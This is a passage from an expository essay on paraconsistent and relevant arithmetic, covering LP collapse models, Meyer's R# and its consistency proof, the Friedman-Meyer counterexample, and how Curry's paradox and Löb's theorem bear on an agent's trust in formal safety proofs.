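The row where A is b and B is f is a counterexample to explosion, since A and "not A" are both at least true while B is false only. It is also a counterexample to *disjunctive syllogism*, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains that the two rules go together because the usual derivation of explosion, due to C. I. Lewis, ends with a disjunctive syllogism. For the contradictory hospital file, "the patient is allergic, or the hospital is on the moon" is true, but the entry "not allergic"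 does not rule out the first half, because the file also lists the patient as allergic.

Modus ponens for material implication fails in the same row, because inferring B from A and "not A, or B" is a form of disjunctive syllogism.

Classical laws that hold without premises are also valid in LP. "A or not A" and "not both A and not A" never have the value f. The law of non-contradiction is therefore valid in LP, even though some of its instances can be false as well as true.

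### Arithmetic with finitely many numbers

LP allows models of arithmetic that are impossible in classical logic. You can build one by sorting the natural numbers into blocks and treating each block as a single number. Replacing a number with another from the same block must never change which block a sum or product falls into. For example, 0, 1 and 2 can each have their own block, with every number from 3 upward in one block, T. Then 2 + 1 = T, T + 1 = T and 2 × 2 = T.

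An equation is true in the model if both sides are in the same block. It is false if some number in the left-hand block differs from some number in the right-hand block. So 1 + 1 = 2 is only true and 1 + 1 = 3 is only false, but 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5 are each both true and false. Paris and Sirokofskich (2008) note in *On LP-Models of Arithmetic* that the statement that a block equals itself is false as well as true exactly when the block contains at least two numbers.

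By the collapsing lemma, every sentence that is true in ordinary arithmetic is at least true in the model, and every false one is at least false in it.

The proof goes from simple sentences to complex ones. If two numbers are equal, they are in the same block, so the equation stays true. If they differ, the equation stays false, even if they now share a block. "Not", "and" and "or" preserve this pattern, because giving their parts an extra value never takes a value away from the whole. "Every number" and "some number" preserve it too, because each block contains at least one ordinary number. So every truth of arithmetic stays true, though it may become false as well.

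The theory of the model is the set of all sentences that are at least true in it. By the lemma, the theory contains every truth of ordinary arithmetic, including those that PA cannot prove. It is complete, meaning that for every sentence A it contains A or "not A". It is also decidable, because a program can evaluate any sentence by trying the four elements 0, 1, 2 and T for each variable. It is non-trivial, because 0 = 1 is false and not also true in the model.

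*Inconsistent models of arithmetic part I* (Priest, 1997) classifies all the finite models of this kind. Robert Meyer and Chris Mortensen had already used finite inconsistent models to show that Meyer's relevant arithmetic R# is non-trivial (Ferguson and Priest, 2021, *Meyer's Relevant Arithmetic*). Priest suggests that the first inconsistent number is larger than the number of possible combinations of particles in the universe, so no practical calculation would reach it.

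The collapsing lemma also implies that the theory proves both its Gödel sentence and that sentence's negation. Because the theory is decidable, arithmetic can express "A is a theorem of this theory", and the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is true in ordinary arithmetic exactly when G is not a theorem. If G were not a theorem, it would be true in ordinary arithmetic, and the collapsing lemma would make it a theorem. So G is a theorem, which makes it false in ordinary arithmetic. "Not G" is then true there, so it is a theorem too. The Gödel sentence of PA, by contrast, is true but unprovable if PA is consistent.

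As Berto points out, the theory also proves that it is non-trivial, because "0 = 1 is not a theorem" is a truth of arithmetic. It even proves "if A is a theorem, then A" for every sentence A. If A is a theorem, A holds in the model, so the implication does too. If A isn't, then "A is not a theorem" is a truth of arithmetic and therefore a theorem. An agent that uses classical logic can't prove this principle because of the Löbian obstacle. But the "if" is material, so LP has no rule for using the principle to infer A from "A is a theorem".

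### What a safety proof no longer rules out

Suppose a controller has two counters. At step x, one holds x·x and the other holds x + 3, and the controller jams if they match. It is safe because no natural number x satisfies x·x = x + 3. At step 2 the counters hold 4 and 5, at step 3 they hold 9 and 6, and the gap keeps growing after that. A second controller, with x + 2 in place of x + 3, jams at step 2, when both counters hold 4.

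In the model where all numbers from 3 upward form the block T, the two equations have these values:

| x | x·x | x + 3 | x·x = x + 3 | x + 2 | x·x = x + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | T | f | 2 | f |
| 1 | 1 | T | f | T | f |
| 2 | T | T | b | T | b |
| T | T | T | b | T | b |

"There is an x with x·x = x + 3" is true in the model because the equation is true at x = 2. It is also false, because the equation is at least false in every row. So the theory proves that the first controller jams at some step and also that it never jams. The values for the second controller are the same, so the theory also proves that this controller never jams, although it jams at step 2. If PA is consistent, a proof in PA that a controller of this kind never jams rules out a jam at every step, but a proof in this theory doesn't rule out a jam even at step 2.

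Starting the block later prevents only some wrong proofs of safety. If it starts at 100, the theory no longer proves that the second controller is safe, because 4 = 4 is now true and not also false. But a controller that compares x·x with x + 90 jams at step 10, when both counters hold 100, and the theory still proves that it never jams. For controllers of this kind, a proof of safety shows only that the counters never match at a value below 100.

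An agent could trust only theorems whose negations are not theorems. No false statement passes this test, because if A is false in ordinary arithmetic, then "not A" is true there and the theory proves it. A program can carry out the test, and some general claims pass it, such as "0 is not the successor of any number". But the first controller's safety claim fails the test, even though it is true.

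If a decidable theory contains all the truths of arithmetic, no program can tell which of its theorems are true in ordinary arithmetic. Such a program could be used to decide arithmetical truth. Because the theory is decidable, a program can check whether a given sentence is a theorem. If it isn't, it is false, and if it is, the supposed program would tell whether it is true. But no program can decide arithmetical truth, because it could then decide which programs halt. So the theory must prove some truths together with their negations, and no program can always tell which of the two is true.

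### Which paraconsistent arithmetics are decidable

The decidable theory above is the complete theory of one model. Deriving theorems from axioms requires a usable conditional, which LP lacks. Tedder's *Axioms for Finite Collapse Models of Arithmetic* (2014) therefore axiomatizes the finite models in a stronger three-valued logic, A3, which adds a new conditional, A → B. If A is only false, A → B is only true; otherwise, A → B has the same value as B. Modus ponens is valid because if A and A → B are both at least true, so is B. However, the collapsing lemma fails for sentences that contain the new conditional, so the axioms have to be checked in each model.

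In *On Consistency and Decidability in Some Paraconsistent Arithmetics*, Tedder (2021) studies Robinson's two weak theories of arithmetic, Q and R, in the logics A3 and RM3. RM3 is a three-valued extension of a relevant logic also called R. In classical logic, Q is the stronger theory, and no consistent extension of either is decidable. In A3, Q has infinitely many extensions that are inconsistent, non-trivial and decidable. They come from models in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so in a model with three elements, 3 equals 0. The same is true of Q in RM3 if one of its axioms uses material implication instead of RM3's own conditional.

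The circular models do not satisfy Robinson's R. One of its axioms states that if x ≤ 1, then x is 0 or 1. In the model with three elements, "2 ≤ 1" is both true and false, because 2 + 2 goes once round the circle and ends at 1. But "2 is 0 or 1" is only false, so the axiom fails. The model with the final block T does satisfy R in A3. If n is below 3, "T ≤ n" is only false, and if n is 3 or more, "T = n" is at least true, so the axiom holds in both cases. Tedder excludes all finite models in which a run of ordinary numbers leads into a circle, but his counterexample works only if the circle has at least two elements, so it does not apply to this model, where T is a circle of one.

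Tedder then adds an axiom scheme to R stating, for each n, that if x is none of the numbers 0, 1, …, n, then x is not at most n. Classical logic would derive this by contraposition, but A3 lacks that rule. With these axioms, the method of Badia and colleagues works again. The theory separates every pair of disjoint listable sets, and every extension of it is undecidable unless it both proves and refutes some Σ₁ sentence, such as "this program halts". The same is true in RM3 with a larger set of extra axioms.

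A decidable extension therefore has to contradict itself about Σ₁ sentences. One such extension is the A3 theory of the model with the final block T, because that model also satisfies the added axioms. Tedder proposes another candidate, the theory of an infinite model that Paris and Sirokofskich constructed. This theory is decidable in LP because it translates into Presburger's arithmetic of addition, and Tedder conjectures that it is also decidable in A3. But all the positive numerals name the same element of the model, so the theory proves both 1 = 2 and 1 ≠ 2, and an agent could hardly use it to count.

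Other infinite models keep the contradictions away from ordinary numbers. Some classical models of PA contain infinitely large numbers after all the ordinary ones, and a logician can merge just the infinite ones, so equations between ordinary numbers stay consistent. The theory then does not prove that the controller that jams at step 2 is safe, because the match at 4 is true and not also false. Tedder suspects that the theories of these models are undecidable but leaves the question open. If he is right, keeping ordinary calculations consistent in this way means giving up the decision procedure that made the finite models attractive.

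### Objections to the argument from informal proof

Critics since Charles Chihara in 1984 have mostly attacked Priest's notion of naive proof. Carrara and Martino recount that a main target was the claim that everything naively provable is true. Mathematicians sometimes accept flawed arguments, so the claim is false if "naive proof" covers every argument they accept. Priest holds that the claim is true by definition, in which case a flawed argument isn't a proof. Carrara and Martino therefore consider an ideal mathematician who never makes mistakes and has unlimited time.

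But it is less clear that a program could check such a mathematician's proofs. Carrara and Martino agree that an ideal mathematician could always recognise a proof, but they see no reason to think this ability is mechanical. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro similarly argues that an algorithm has to specify each step without relying on intuition, and that "check whether this is a good proof" is not such a step.

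Berto replies that critics cannot use Gödel's theorem to show that naive proof is not mechanical, because their argument assumes that naive proof is consistent, which is the point in dispute. Berto's reply is correct, but it answers only one argument against step 1 and doesn't supply the missing algorithm. Priest's argument from learning is meant to show that such an algorithm must exist. Carrara and Martino respond that people understand what a proof is because they understand truth and knowledge, and that they don't need a fixed list of rules.

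Priest's argument gives little reason to think that an AI agent that acts on formal proofs must be inconsistent. The agent's proof checker is a program, so step 1 is not in doubt. But nothing in the meaning of "proof" guarantees that the agent's axioms are true, so Priest's reason for the first principle doesn't apply to its system.

Carrara and Martino also argue that a mechanical notion of naive proof would not by itself produce a contradiction. Suppose some program lists exactly the arithmetical sentences that are naively provable, but nobody can prove that everything on its list is true. The program's Gödel sentence may then be true but impossible for anyone to prove, a possibility Gödel considered in a 1951 lecture. To get a contradiction, someone would have to prove that this particular program is sound. If they could also prove that the program lists every naive proof, an argument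 related to Curry's paradox would threaten to make the theory trivial.

In his main objection, from 2002, Shapiro granted Priest's conclusion and examined its consequences. He added a truth predicate with Priest's semantics to PA, which gives a precisely defined theory that proves its own soundness and its own Gödel sentence G. The theory's derivation of G has some code number g, and a routine calculation confirms that g codes a derivation of G. But G is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a derivation of G, so the theory also proves that g does not. Anyone who believes the theory is sound therefore has to accept a true contradiction about a specific number. Even very weak systems of arithmetic prove all true statements of this simple kind, so PA and Robinson's Q would also be inconsistent.

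Priest can accept all this and reply that numbers like g are too large to matter in practice. Berto finds a similar attitude in Ludwig Wittgenstein, who took Gödel's proof to produce a contradiction and asked whether it did any harm. But the size of g doesn't make the contradiction harmless for a reasoner that checks proofs. A derivation that would fit in a book can have an astronomically large code. A contradiction about g is then a contradiction about whether that book contains a correct derivation, which is what the reasoner is supposed to check.

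### Recovering classical inferences

Most sentences an agent uses will never be involved in a contradiction, so giving up disjunctive syllogism everywhere seems excessive. *Adaptive logics*, which Diderik Batens and his colleagues in Ghent developed, allow classical inferences by default. Suppose a reasoner is told that a valve is open, and that either the valve is not open or the tank is draining. It infers that the tank is draining, on the condition that "the valve is open" does not turn out to be contradictory. If it later derives that the valve is not open, it withdraws the conclusion.

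Vermeir (1999), in *Inconsistency-Adaptive Arithmetic*, applies this method to arithmetic with a first inconsistent number L, where L = L + 1. He has three complaints about the LP version:

- It is possible to add the false axiom that some number below L equals its own successor without making the theory trivial, so the theory leaves out something important about small numbers.
- Without a conditional that allows modus ponens, stating that the numbers up to L are different from one another takes about L axioms.
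- LP guarantees that 2 + 3 = 5 is true, but it does not rule out models in which it is false as well.

Vermeir uses a logic with a conditional that obeys modus ponens. In this logic, PA's axiom that numbers with the same successor are equal would turn L = L + 1 into 0 = 1, by stepping down one number at a time. He therefore replaces the axiom with its contrapositive, that different numbers have different successors. The adaptive logic uses only models with as few contradictions as the axioms allow. In these models, equations between numbers below L behave classically, and modus tollens and disjunctive syllogism hold as long as the sentences involved are consistent.

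The drawback is that a proof no longer settles a question permanently. In an 18-line example, Vermeir derives a conclusion, withdraws it, restores it after learning more about where the contradiction lies, and then withdraws it again. A conclusion counts as *finally derived* if its line is not withdrawn and any extension of the proof that withdraws it can be extended further to restore it. To verify this, a checker has to consider every possible extension of the proof, whereas in an ordinary system it only has to check the lines already written.

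Vermeir's arithmetic avoids this problem in principle. He shows that all the models with as few contradictions as possible are copies of a single finite model, so a program could evaluate each sentence there directly. But the program might have to try every element of the model for each variable, and if L is as large as Priest suggests, no physical computer could do that. The adaptive logic also doesn't restore the guarantee that a safety proof gives in PA. However large L is, L·L = L + 3 holds in the model, so Vermeir's theory still proves that the safe controller jams at some step.

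## The view that arithmetic should be rebuilt in relevant logic

Robert Meyer, a logician at the Australian National University, wanted the protection of a paraconsistent logic without accepting any contradictions. His arithmetic, R#, keeps the axioms of PA and changes only the logic, so that a contradiction, if one turned up, could not be used to prove false multiplication results. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, a typescript from about 1976 that was unpublished in his lifetime, Meyer (2021) announced that this change "repeals Gödel's famous second theorem". He argued that R# has a consistency proof so simple that anyone who can count to three can check it.

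Meyer accepted Gödel's mathematics. He agreed that R# is incomplete and that PA cannot prove the usual sentence expressing its own consistency. He disputed the conclusion logicians had drawn, that only a stronger and therefore more doubtful system can prove a system of arithmetic consistent. David Hilbert had asked for a *finitary* consistency proof, one that uses only concrete, checkable operations on finite objects. Most logicians believe that Gödel's second theorem rules this out for arithmetic, but Meyer thought that Hilbert had merely used the wrong logic.

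### The system R#

R# adds the Peano axioms to the relevant logic R. The logic has a conditional, →, that obeys modus ponens. It keeps contraction and the law of excluded middle, but it lacks explosion and does not allow us to infer "A → B" from B alone. With x′ for the successor of x, Meyer (2021), in *Relevant Arithmetic*, a short abstract that first appeared in 1976, gives these axioms:

1. x = y ↔ x′ = y′
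2. x = y → (x = z → y = z)
3. x′ ≠ 0
4. Adding 0 to x gives x.
5. Adding y′ to x gives the successor of x + y.
6. Multiplying x by 0 gives 0.
7. Multiplying x by y′ gives the same result as adding x to x × y.

There is also a rule of induction: from A(0) and A(x) → A(x′), infer A(x).

R# can still express material implication, but for Meyer this only records facts, while a relevant implication requires a lawful connection. Because 0 = 2 is false, it materially implies 0 = 1. But identifying 0 with 2 does not force us to identify 0 with 1, since in arithmetic modulo 2, 0 equals 2 but not 1. R# does not prove the relevant implication 0 = 2 → 0 = 1.

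R# does prove 0 = 2 → 0 = 4. Adding 2 to both sides of 0 = 2 gives 2 = 4, and combining this with 0 = 2 gives 0 = 4. The argument uses the premise twice, so it relies on contraction. *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* (Slaney, 2024) gives the general rule that, for any numerals, R# proves a = b → c = d exactly when the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d. Every number divides 0, so R# also proves 3 = 5 → 7 = 7, and Meyer admitted that this looks like the kind of irrelevance his logic was meant to exclude.

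Elementary arithmetic mostly survives in R#, which proves every true equation between particular numbers, refutes every false one, and proves general laws such as x + y = y + x. Induction takes more care because the step from A(x) to A(x′) has to be a relevant implication. Meyer found that he could often repair a textbook proof by adding a true premise that the textbook left unstated.

### An arithmetic with two numbers

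Meyer's consistency proof uses a model whose only numbers are 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Sentences take the three values of Priest's LP: true only (t), false only (f) or both (b). "Not", "and" and "or" work as they do in LP. The conditional comes from the logic RM3:

| A → B | B is t | B is b | B is f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is t** | t | f | f |
| **A is b** | t | b | f |
| **A is f** | t | t | t |

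The accepted values are t and b, and the three values rank f, b, t from lowest to highest. A → B has an accepted value exactly when B ranks at least as high as A. An equation has the value b if its two sides are the same number and f otherwise.

Every axiom then has an accepted value, whatever numbers the variables stand for:

- **Axiom 1.** Taking successors modulo 2 never makes different numbers equal, so x = y and x′ = y′ have the same value. A conditional between equal values is acceptable in both directions.
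- **Axiom 2.** If x and y differ, the first equation is f and the whole conditional is t. If they are the same, then x = z and y = z have the same value, so the inner conditional is b or t, which ranks at least as high as the b of x = y.
- **Axiom 3.** When x is 0, the axiom states that 1 ≠ 0, which is t. When x is 1, it states that 0 ≠ 0, which is b because 0 = 0 is b.
- **Axioms 4 to 7.** These equations hold in arithmetic modulo 2, so they have the value b.
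- **The axioms of R.** Each axiom for the connectives contains at most three different letters, so a table with 27 rows or fewer settles it. The axioms for "every number" are just as easy to check, because "every number" covers only two cases here and takes the lower of their values.

The rules never lead from accepted values to f. For modus ponens, if A and A → B both have accepted values, then B ranks at least as high as A, so B's value is also accepted. For induction, if A(0) and A(0) → A(1) have accepted values, so does A(1), and there are no other numbers to consider.

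So every theorem of R# has the value t or b. But 0 = 1 has the value f, so R# does not prove it. The same argument fails for PA because PA has explosion. In the model, 0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0 both have the value b, and explosion would lead from them to 0 = 1.

Meyer and Mortensen (2021), in *Inconsistent Models for Relevant Arithmetics*, first published in 1984, extended the method to any modulus. Every false equation between particular numbers has the value f for some modulus. The equation 2 + 2 = 6 has the value b modulo 2 because both sides are even, but it has the value f modulo 3 because 4 leaves a remainder of 1 and 6 leaves none. In general, if the two sides of a false equation differ by d, they leave different remainders modulo d + 1.

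The method also covers school algebra. If R# proved the incorrect identity (x + y)(x + y) = xx + xy + yy, it would also prove 4 = 3, by substituting 1 for both variables. The model modulo 2 rules out a proof of 4 = 3, so R# does not prove the identity.

### Six meanings of "consistent"

How much this proves depends on what "consistent" means. Meyer, in *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##* (1996), lists six meanings, from the weakest to the strongest:

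1. Some formula has no proof.
2. 0 = 1 has no proof.
3. No false equation between particular numbers has a proof.
4. No incorrect polynomial identity has a proof.
5. 0 ≠ 0 has no proof.
6. No formula has a proof along with its negation.

In PA these senses of consistency are all equivalent, because each implies the ones before it and, by explosion, the first implies the last. Without explosion they may not be equivalent. The set of sentences with accepted values in the two-number model is consistent in senses 1 and 2. But it contains 0 = 2, so it is inconsistent in sense 3, and it contains both 0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0, so it is inconsistent in senses 5 and 6.

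For R#, the modular models give a finitary proof of senses 1 to 4. They cannot establish sense 5, because 0 ≠ 0 has the value b in all of them. Sense 6, negation-consistency, is no easier to establish. For every A, R# proves that "A and not A" implies 0 ≠ 0, so any provable contradiction would make 0 ≠ 0 provable too.

A cleverer finitary method would not help. Slaney describes a translation between the two systems under which PA proves a sentence A that contains no relevant implications exactly when R# proves "A or 0 ≠ 0". Suppose R# proved its own negation-consistency.

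- PA proves everything that R# does, if we read → as material implication. So PA would also prove that R# is negation-consistent.
- If PA were inconsistent, it would prove 0 = 1, and R# would prove "0 = 1 or 0 ≠ 0". In R#, 0 = 1 implies 0 ≠ 0, so R# would prove 0 ≠ 0 and be inconsistent too.
- PA can verify that last argument. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

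Meyer accepted this. He warned readers who had hoped for sense 6 that R# faces the same barrier as PA, and argued that the other senses matter more. In his view, people want to know that arithmetic gives correct sums, and an isolated contradiction about some obscure sentence would do little harm.

This is a serious limitation for a system that verifies software, because many safety claims are not equations. For example, the controller jams if x·x ever equals x + 2, which happens at step 2. The false claim that it never jams is "for every x, x·x ≠ x + 2". In a modular model an equation is never t, so its negation is never f, and this false claim has an accepted value in every modular model. The finitary proof therefore does not rule out that R# proves it.

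R# is still as trustworthy as PA here. If R# proved the false claim, it would contradict its own proof that 2·2 = 2 + 2, and PA would be inconsistent too. Meyer's new proof adds no assurance in this case, but it does help when a compiler replaces one polynomial with another to save time, because R# provably cannot certify a wrong replacement.

### Why Löb's theorem does not refute the proof

Meyer claims that the check of the two-number model is so elementary that R# can carry it out itself and prove a sentence stating that 0 = 1 has no proof in R#. The translation guarantees a slightly weaker result: because PA can formalise the check, R# proves "0 = 1 has no proof in R#, or 0 ≠ 0". Whether proving such a sentence shows that R# is reliable is a separate question.

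Meyer claims that R# proves "not □(0 = 1)", where □ means "provable in R#". By Löb's theorem, a classical theory that proved this about itself would also prove 0 = 1. R# does not prove 0 = 1, so if Meyer is right, some part of Löb's argument must fail for R#.

Meyer himself discusses Gödel's version, which ends by applying modus ponens to the material implication "if the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence holds". For material implication, modus ponens is disjunctive syllogism (from "A or B" and "not A", infer B), which relevant logicians call γ. Meyer notes that R# does not obey this rule. The reconstruction below applies the same idea to Löb's theorem, where the answer depends on how we read the "if" in Löb's eleven steps.

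If the conditional is material implication, the hypothesis is easy to get, because R# can infer "not □(0 = 1), or 0 = 1" from "not □(0 = 1)". But modus ponens is now γ, and the theorems of R# are not closed under γ. Steps 3, 9 and 11 use modus ponens, so they fail, and the steps that chain implications together fail for similar reasons. The second derivability condition, D2, also fails, because it would now mean that the theorems of R# are closed under γ.

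If → is relevant implication, R# has modus ponens, chaining and contraction, but it lacks the hypothesis □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. In R#, "not A" is equivalent to A → 0 ≠ 0, so a proof of "not □(0 = 1)" gives only □(0 = 1) → 0 ≠ 0. To derive the hypothesis from this, R# would need 0 ≠ 0 to imply 0 = 1. R# does not prove that implication, because it fails in the two-number model, where 0 ≠ 0 has the value b and 0 = 1 has the value f.

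This second reading also fits Meyer's division between the six senses. "0 ≠ 0 has no proof" is equivalent in R# to □(0 ≠ 0) → 0 ≠ 0, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem for 0 ≠ 0. If the derivability conditions hold for relevant implication, R# can prove this only if it also proves 0 ≠ 0. Under the same conditions, R# would prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b), the principle an agent needs to approve its successor, only for actions that it could already prove safe, so the Löbian obstacle would remain.

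### A theorem that R# misses

Although γ is not a rule of R#, it might still have been *admissible*, which means that whenever R# proves the premises it also proves the conclusion. Meyer hoped it was, because R# would then have proved every theorem of PA that can be stated without relevant implication. He also saw that no elementary argument could establish admissibility, because such an argument, combined with the finitary proof that R# does not prove 0 = 1, would have shown that PA doesn't prove it either, and so that PA is consistent.

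In 1992 Harvey Friedman and Meyer showed that γ is not admissible. Their counterexample, as Ferguson and Priest state it, is the *quadratic residue formula*:

∀x ∃y ∀z ∃a ∃b ( a(2x + 1) + b(y − z²) = 1 )

Here a and b may be negative, and moving terms across the equals sign removes the subtraction. Two whole numbers have no common factor above 1 exactly when some multiple of one and some multiple of the other add up to 1. So the formula means that for every odd number n there is a y such that, for every z, y − z² and n have no common factor above 1, and PA proves this. For n = 15, y = 2 works because squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, and 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5, so 2 − z² is never a multiple of either.

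Friedman and Meyer show that R# does not prove the formula by letting the variables range over all complex numbers, where the formula is false. When x = −½, 2x + 1 is 0, so the formula requires some y for which b(y − z²) = 1 has a solution b for every z. No such y exists, because every complex number has a square root, and when z is a square root of y, the left-hand side is 0.

The complex numbers satisfy induction. Any property that a formula of arithmetic can define holds for either only finitely many complex numbers or all but finitely many. Suppose such a property holds for 0 and passes from each number to its successor. Then it holds for 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it has only finitely many exceptions. But if c were an exception, c − 1, c − 2 and so on would be too, giving infinitely many exceptions, so the property must hold for every complex number.

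The complex numbers also satisfy the other axioms of R#, with → read as material implication, except axiom 3, which fails because 0 is the successor of −1. Any proof of the quadratic residue formula from the Peano axioms must therefore use axiom 3, the only one that contains a negation. The formula contains no negation, and any negation-free formula that R# proves has a proof without negation. Such a proof could not use axiom 3, so R# does not prove the quadratic residue formula.

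The translation turns this into a counterexample to γ. PA proves the formula, so R# proves "0 ≠ 0, or the formula". R# also proves 0 = 0. Applying γ to these two theorems would give the formula, which R# does not prove.

Weber (2021), in *Relevant Arithmetic and Mathematical Pluralism*, objects that this argument uses classical logic throughout, including γ itself. He suggests that a committed relevant mathematician could treat the matter as still open. But that would not supply a proof of the formula in R#, which anyone using R# to check mathematics would need. Weber also notes that the best result in favour of γ, which concerns a stronger system, relies on the same kind of reasoning.

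### Stronger and weaker systems

That stronger system, R##, adds the *ω-rule*, which lets us infer "A holds for every number" from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. Meyer proved that γ is admissible in R##, and that R## contains every truth of arithmetic that can be stated without relevant implication, including all the theorems of PA.

The modular models are still models of R##, because the infinite list of premises covers each of their finitely many numbers. So R## does not prove 0 = 1. It is also negation-consistent, since γ would turn a proof of 0 ≠ 0 into a proof of 0 = 1. Meyer says that the limit from Gödel's theorem reappears in the proof that γ is admissible. That proof is not constructive, so negation-consistency still has no finitary proof.

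A program cannot use R##, because no machine can check the infinitely many premises its ω-rule requires, and no program can list its theorems. Weber says most people think the ω-rule offers no practical guidance. Some logicians have hoped for an intermediate system that recovers PA with ordinary finite proofs and keeps the finitary guarantee. Weber knew of none in 2021, and he thinks it is misguided to hope that a paraconsistent system could keep everything γ yields.

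Slaney considers a different weakness of R#, which is that it does not extend properly to fractions. He asks for three things:

- Fractions should obey the usual laws of equality.
- a/b = c/d should be equivalent to ad = bc.
- Adding fractions should not produce new theorems about whole numbers.

No extension of R# satisfies all three. Since 4/6 equals 2/3, the laws of equality give "if 4/6 = 1/1, then 2/3 = 1/1". By the second condition, this means 4 = 6 → 2 = 3. But modulo 2, the equation 4 = 6 has the value b and 2 = 3 has the value f, so R# does not prove this implication.

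One response is to treat statements about fractions as abbreviations for statements about whole numbers. Equality between fractions is then no longer transitive, so x = y and y = z need not imply x = z. Another is to keep only half of the second condition, the inference from ad = bc to a/b = c/d. This looks workable, but all fractions become equal in the modular models, so those models give no information about fractions.

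The third response is to strengthen R#. Slaney's system R♮ adds the axiom 0 = x′ → 0 = 1, which allows cancellation (if ax′ = bx′, then a = b). R♮ satisfies all three conditions. It also recovers every theorem of PA that contains no relevant implication, including the quadratic residue formula, because γ is admissible for such sentences. It is still unknown whether γ is admissible for all sentences of R♮.

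However, the new axiom rules out the models behind Meyer's proof. Modulo 5, the successor of 4 is 0, so the axiom with x = 4 leads from b to f. The only finite model left has a single number. All equations are true in it, including 0 = 1, so it cannot show that R♮ doesn't prove 0 = 1. It does show that R♮ fails to prove some formulas, such as 0 ≠ 0 → 2 + 2 = 4. R♮ therefore has a finitary proof of consistency only in the weakest of Meyer's senses. Given Slaney's result, any proof that R♮ does not prove 0 = 1 would also prove that PA is consistent.

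Ross Brady instead weakened the logic. His arithmetic MC# uses a relevant logic weaker than R, designed to capture when the meaning of one sentence contains that of another. Ferguson and Priest report that he first showed how MC# can encode the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. He later showed that MC# can consistently represent the general recursive functions, which include everything a program can compute. So MC# can describe any individual computation, but proving general statements about computations, such as that a program never fails on any input, requires more than representing these functions.

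### Did Meyer repeal the second theorem?

Meyer also argued that the second theorem misdescribes consistency. When PA does not prove a sentence A, the statement "A has no proof in PA" is true, but PA sometimes cannot prove that statement. He concluded that PA's symbol for "not" does not mean "not". If so, PA cannot express its own consistency, and we learn little from its failure to prove the usual consistency sentence.

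Weber replies that this comes close to insisting from the outset that a good formalisation of arithmetic must escape Gödel's theorems. The argument also counts against R#, which is incomplete too. Meyer himself shows this using Yuri Matiyasevich's theorem that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. It follows that R# cannot prove of some polynomial equation without a solution that it has none. Meyer conceded that Gödel's results limit how classical negation in R# can be.

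In Weber's view, whether Meyer repealed the theorem depends on whether there is one true arithmetic. If different logics give different, equally legitimate arithmetics, Gödel's theorem about PA stands, and Meyer proved something else about another system. If there is one true arithmetic, Meyer needs it to be relevant arithmetic, and a critic can reply that a theory with a two-number model isn't about the natural numbers.

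Weber also tests Meyer's hope that ordinary mathematics would survive the change of logic almost intact. Suppose we define a prime as a number p above 1 such that every number above 1 either does not divide p or equals p. Euclid's lemma states that if a prime p divides x × y, it divides x or y. Weber can derive only that p divides x, or p divides y, or p ≠ p. Ruling out the last case would require γ. This extra case carries over to later theorems, so a number has only one prime factorisation unless some prime differs from itself. If primes are defined with → instead, Weber can no longer show that every number above 1 is prime or composite.

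He concludes that Meyer is probably wrong if he meant that relevant logic describes how mathematicians actually reason. Meyer's view could still be a proposal for how they ought to reason. Mathematicians would then have to accept weaker theorems about primes and give up the quadratic residue formula. In return, they would get a finitary guarantee that covers equations but not contradictions.

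## Removing the rule that lets a premise be used twice

Meyer's relevant arithmetic gives up explosion but keeps contraction, and nothing in its logic blocks Löb's proof for relevant implication. In a logic that keeps explosion but gives up contraction, the proof fails at step 7. Curry's paradox depends on the same step, which suggests that contraction is the rule that matters. But a theory of arithmetic can restore much of contraction even when its logic omits it.

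### Curry's paradox and Löb's theorem

Haskell Curry published his paradox in 1942. It assumes the *T-schema*, the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes (True(B) ↔ B for every sentence B). Let A be any sentence, however absurd, and let κ be the sentence "if κ is true, then A". The table shows the derivation of A beside Löb's proof, whose steps are numbered as before.

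| Curry's paradox | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|
| κ ↔ (True(κ) → A) | (F) ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) |
| True(κ) → (True(κ) → A), from the T-schema | 6. □ψ → (□ψ → □φ), from D1, D2 and D3 |
| **True(κ) → A, by contraction** | **7. □ψ → □φ, by contraction** |
| | 8. □ψ → φ, from the hypothesis □φ → φ |
| κ | 9. ψ |
| True(κ), from the T-schema | 10. □ψ, from D1 |
| A, by modus ponens | 11. φ, by modus ponens |

The paradox uses the assumption True(κ) twice. The first use gives κ, the conditional "if κ is true, then A", and the second supplies the "if" part of that conditional. Löb's proof uses □ψ twice in a similar way, and neither argument needs negation or explosion.

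Graham Priest compares the two arguments in an essay for Inference (2021). Someone who believes that some contradictions are true can accept the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), but nobody can accept Curry's paradox, because it proves every sentence directly. Priest wants arithmetic to prove □A → A for every A, so he needs Löb's proof to fail at either contraction or modus ponens. He finds contraction more dubious, but he suspects that arithmetic without it would lose many standard theorems, so he prefers to reject modus ponens for material implication.

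### The second theorem with almost no logic

The comparison concerns one proof of Löb's theorem, and a different proof might not need contraction. Beklemishev and Shamkanov therefore looked for very general conditions under which the second theorem holds. They start from the same bare systems as in their version of the first theorem, where x ≤ y means that y is derivable from x. To these they add □x, "x is provable", and ⊠x, "x is refutable". Refutability needs its own symbol because the system may have no negation. The sentence ⊠⊤ means that the axiom ⊤ is refutable, so it expresses the system's inconsistency. The conditions are:

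- **C1.** If x ≤ y, then □x ≤ □y and ⊠y ≤ ⊠x.
- **C2.** ⊤ ≤ ⊠⊥. The system proves that ⊥ is refutable.
- **C3.** If x ≤ □y and x ≤ ⊠y, then x ≤ ⊠⊤. If x implies that some y is both provable and refutable, then x implies that the system is inconsistent.
- **C4.** ⊠x ≤ □⊠x. If x is refutable, then it is provable that x is refutable.

Suppose that the system also has a sentence p equivalent to ⊠p, or "this sentence is refutable". Then if the system is consistent, it cannot refute ⊠⊤, which means that it cannot rule out its own inconsistency. The proof is short:

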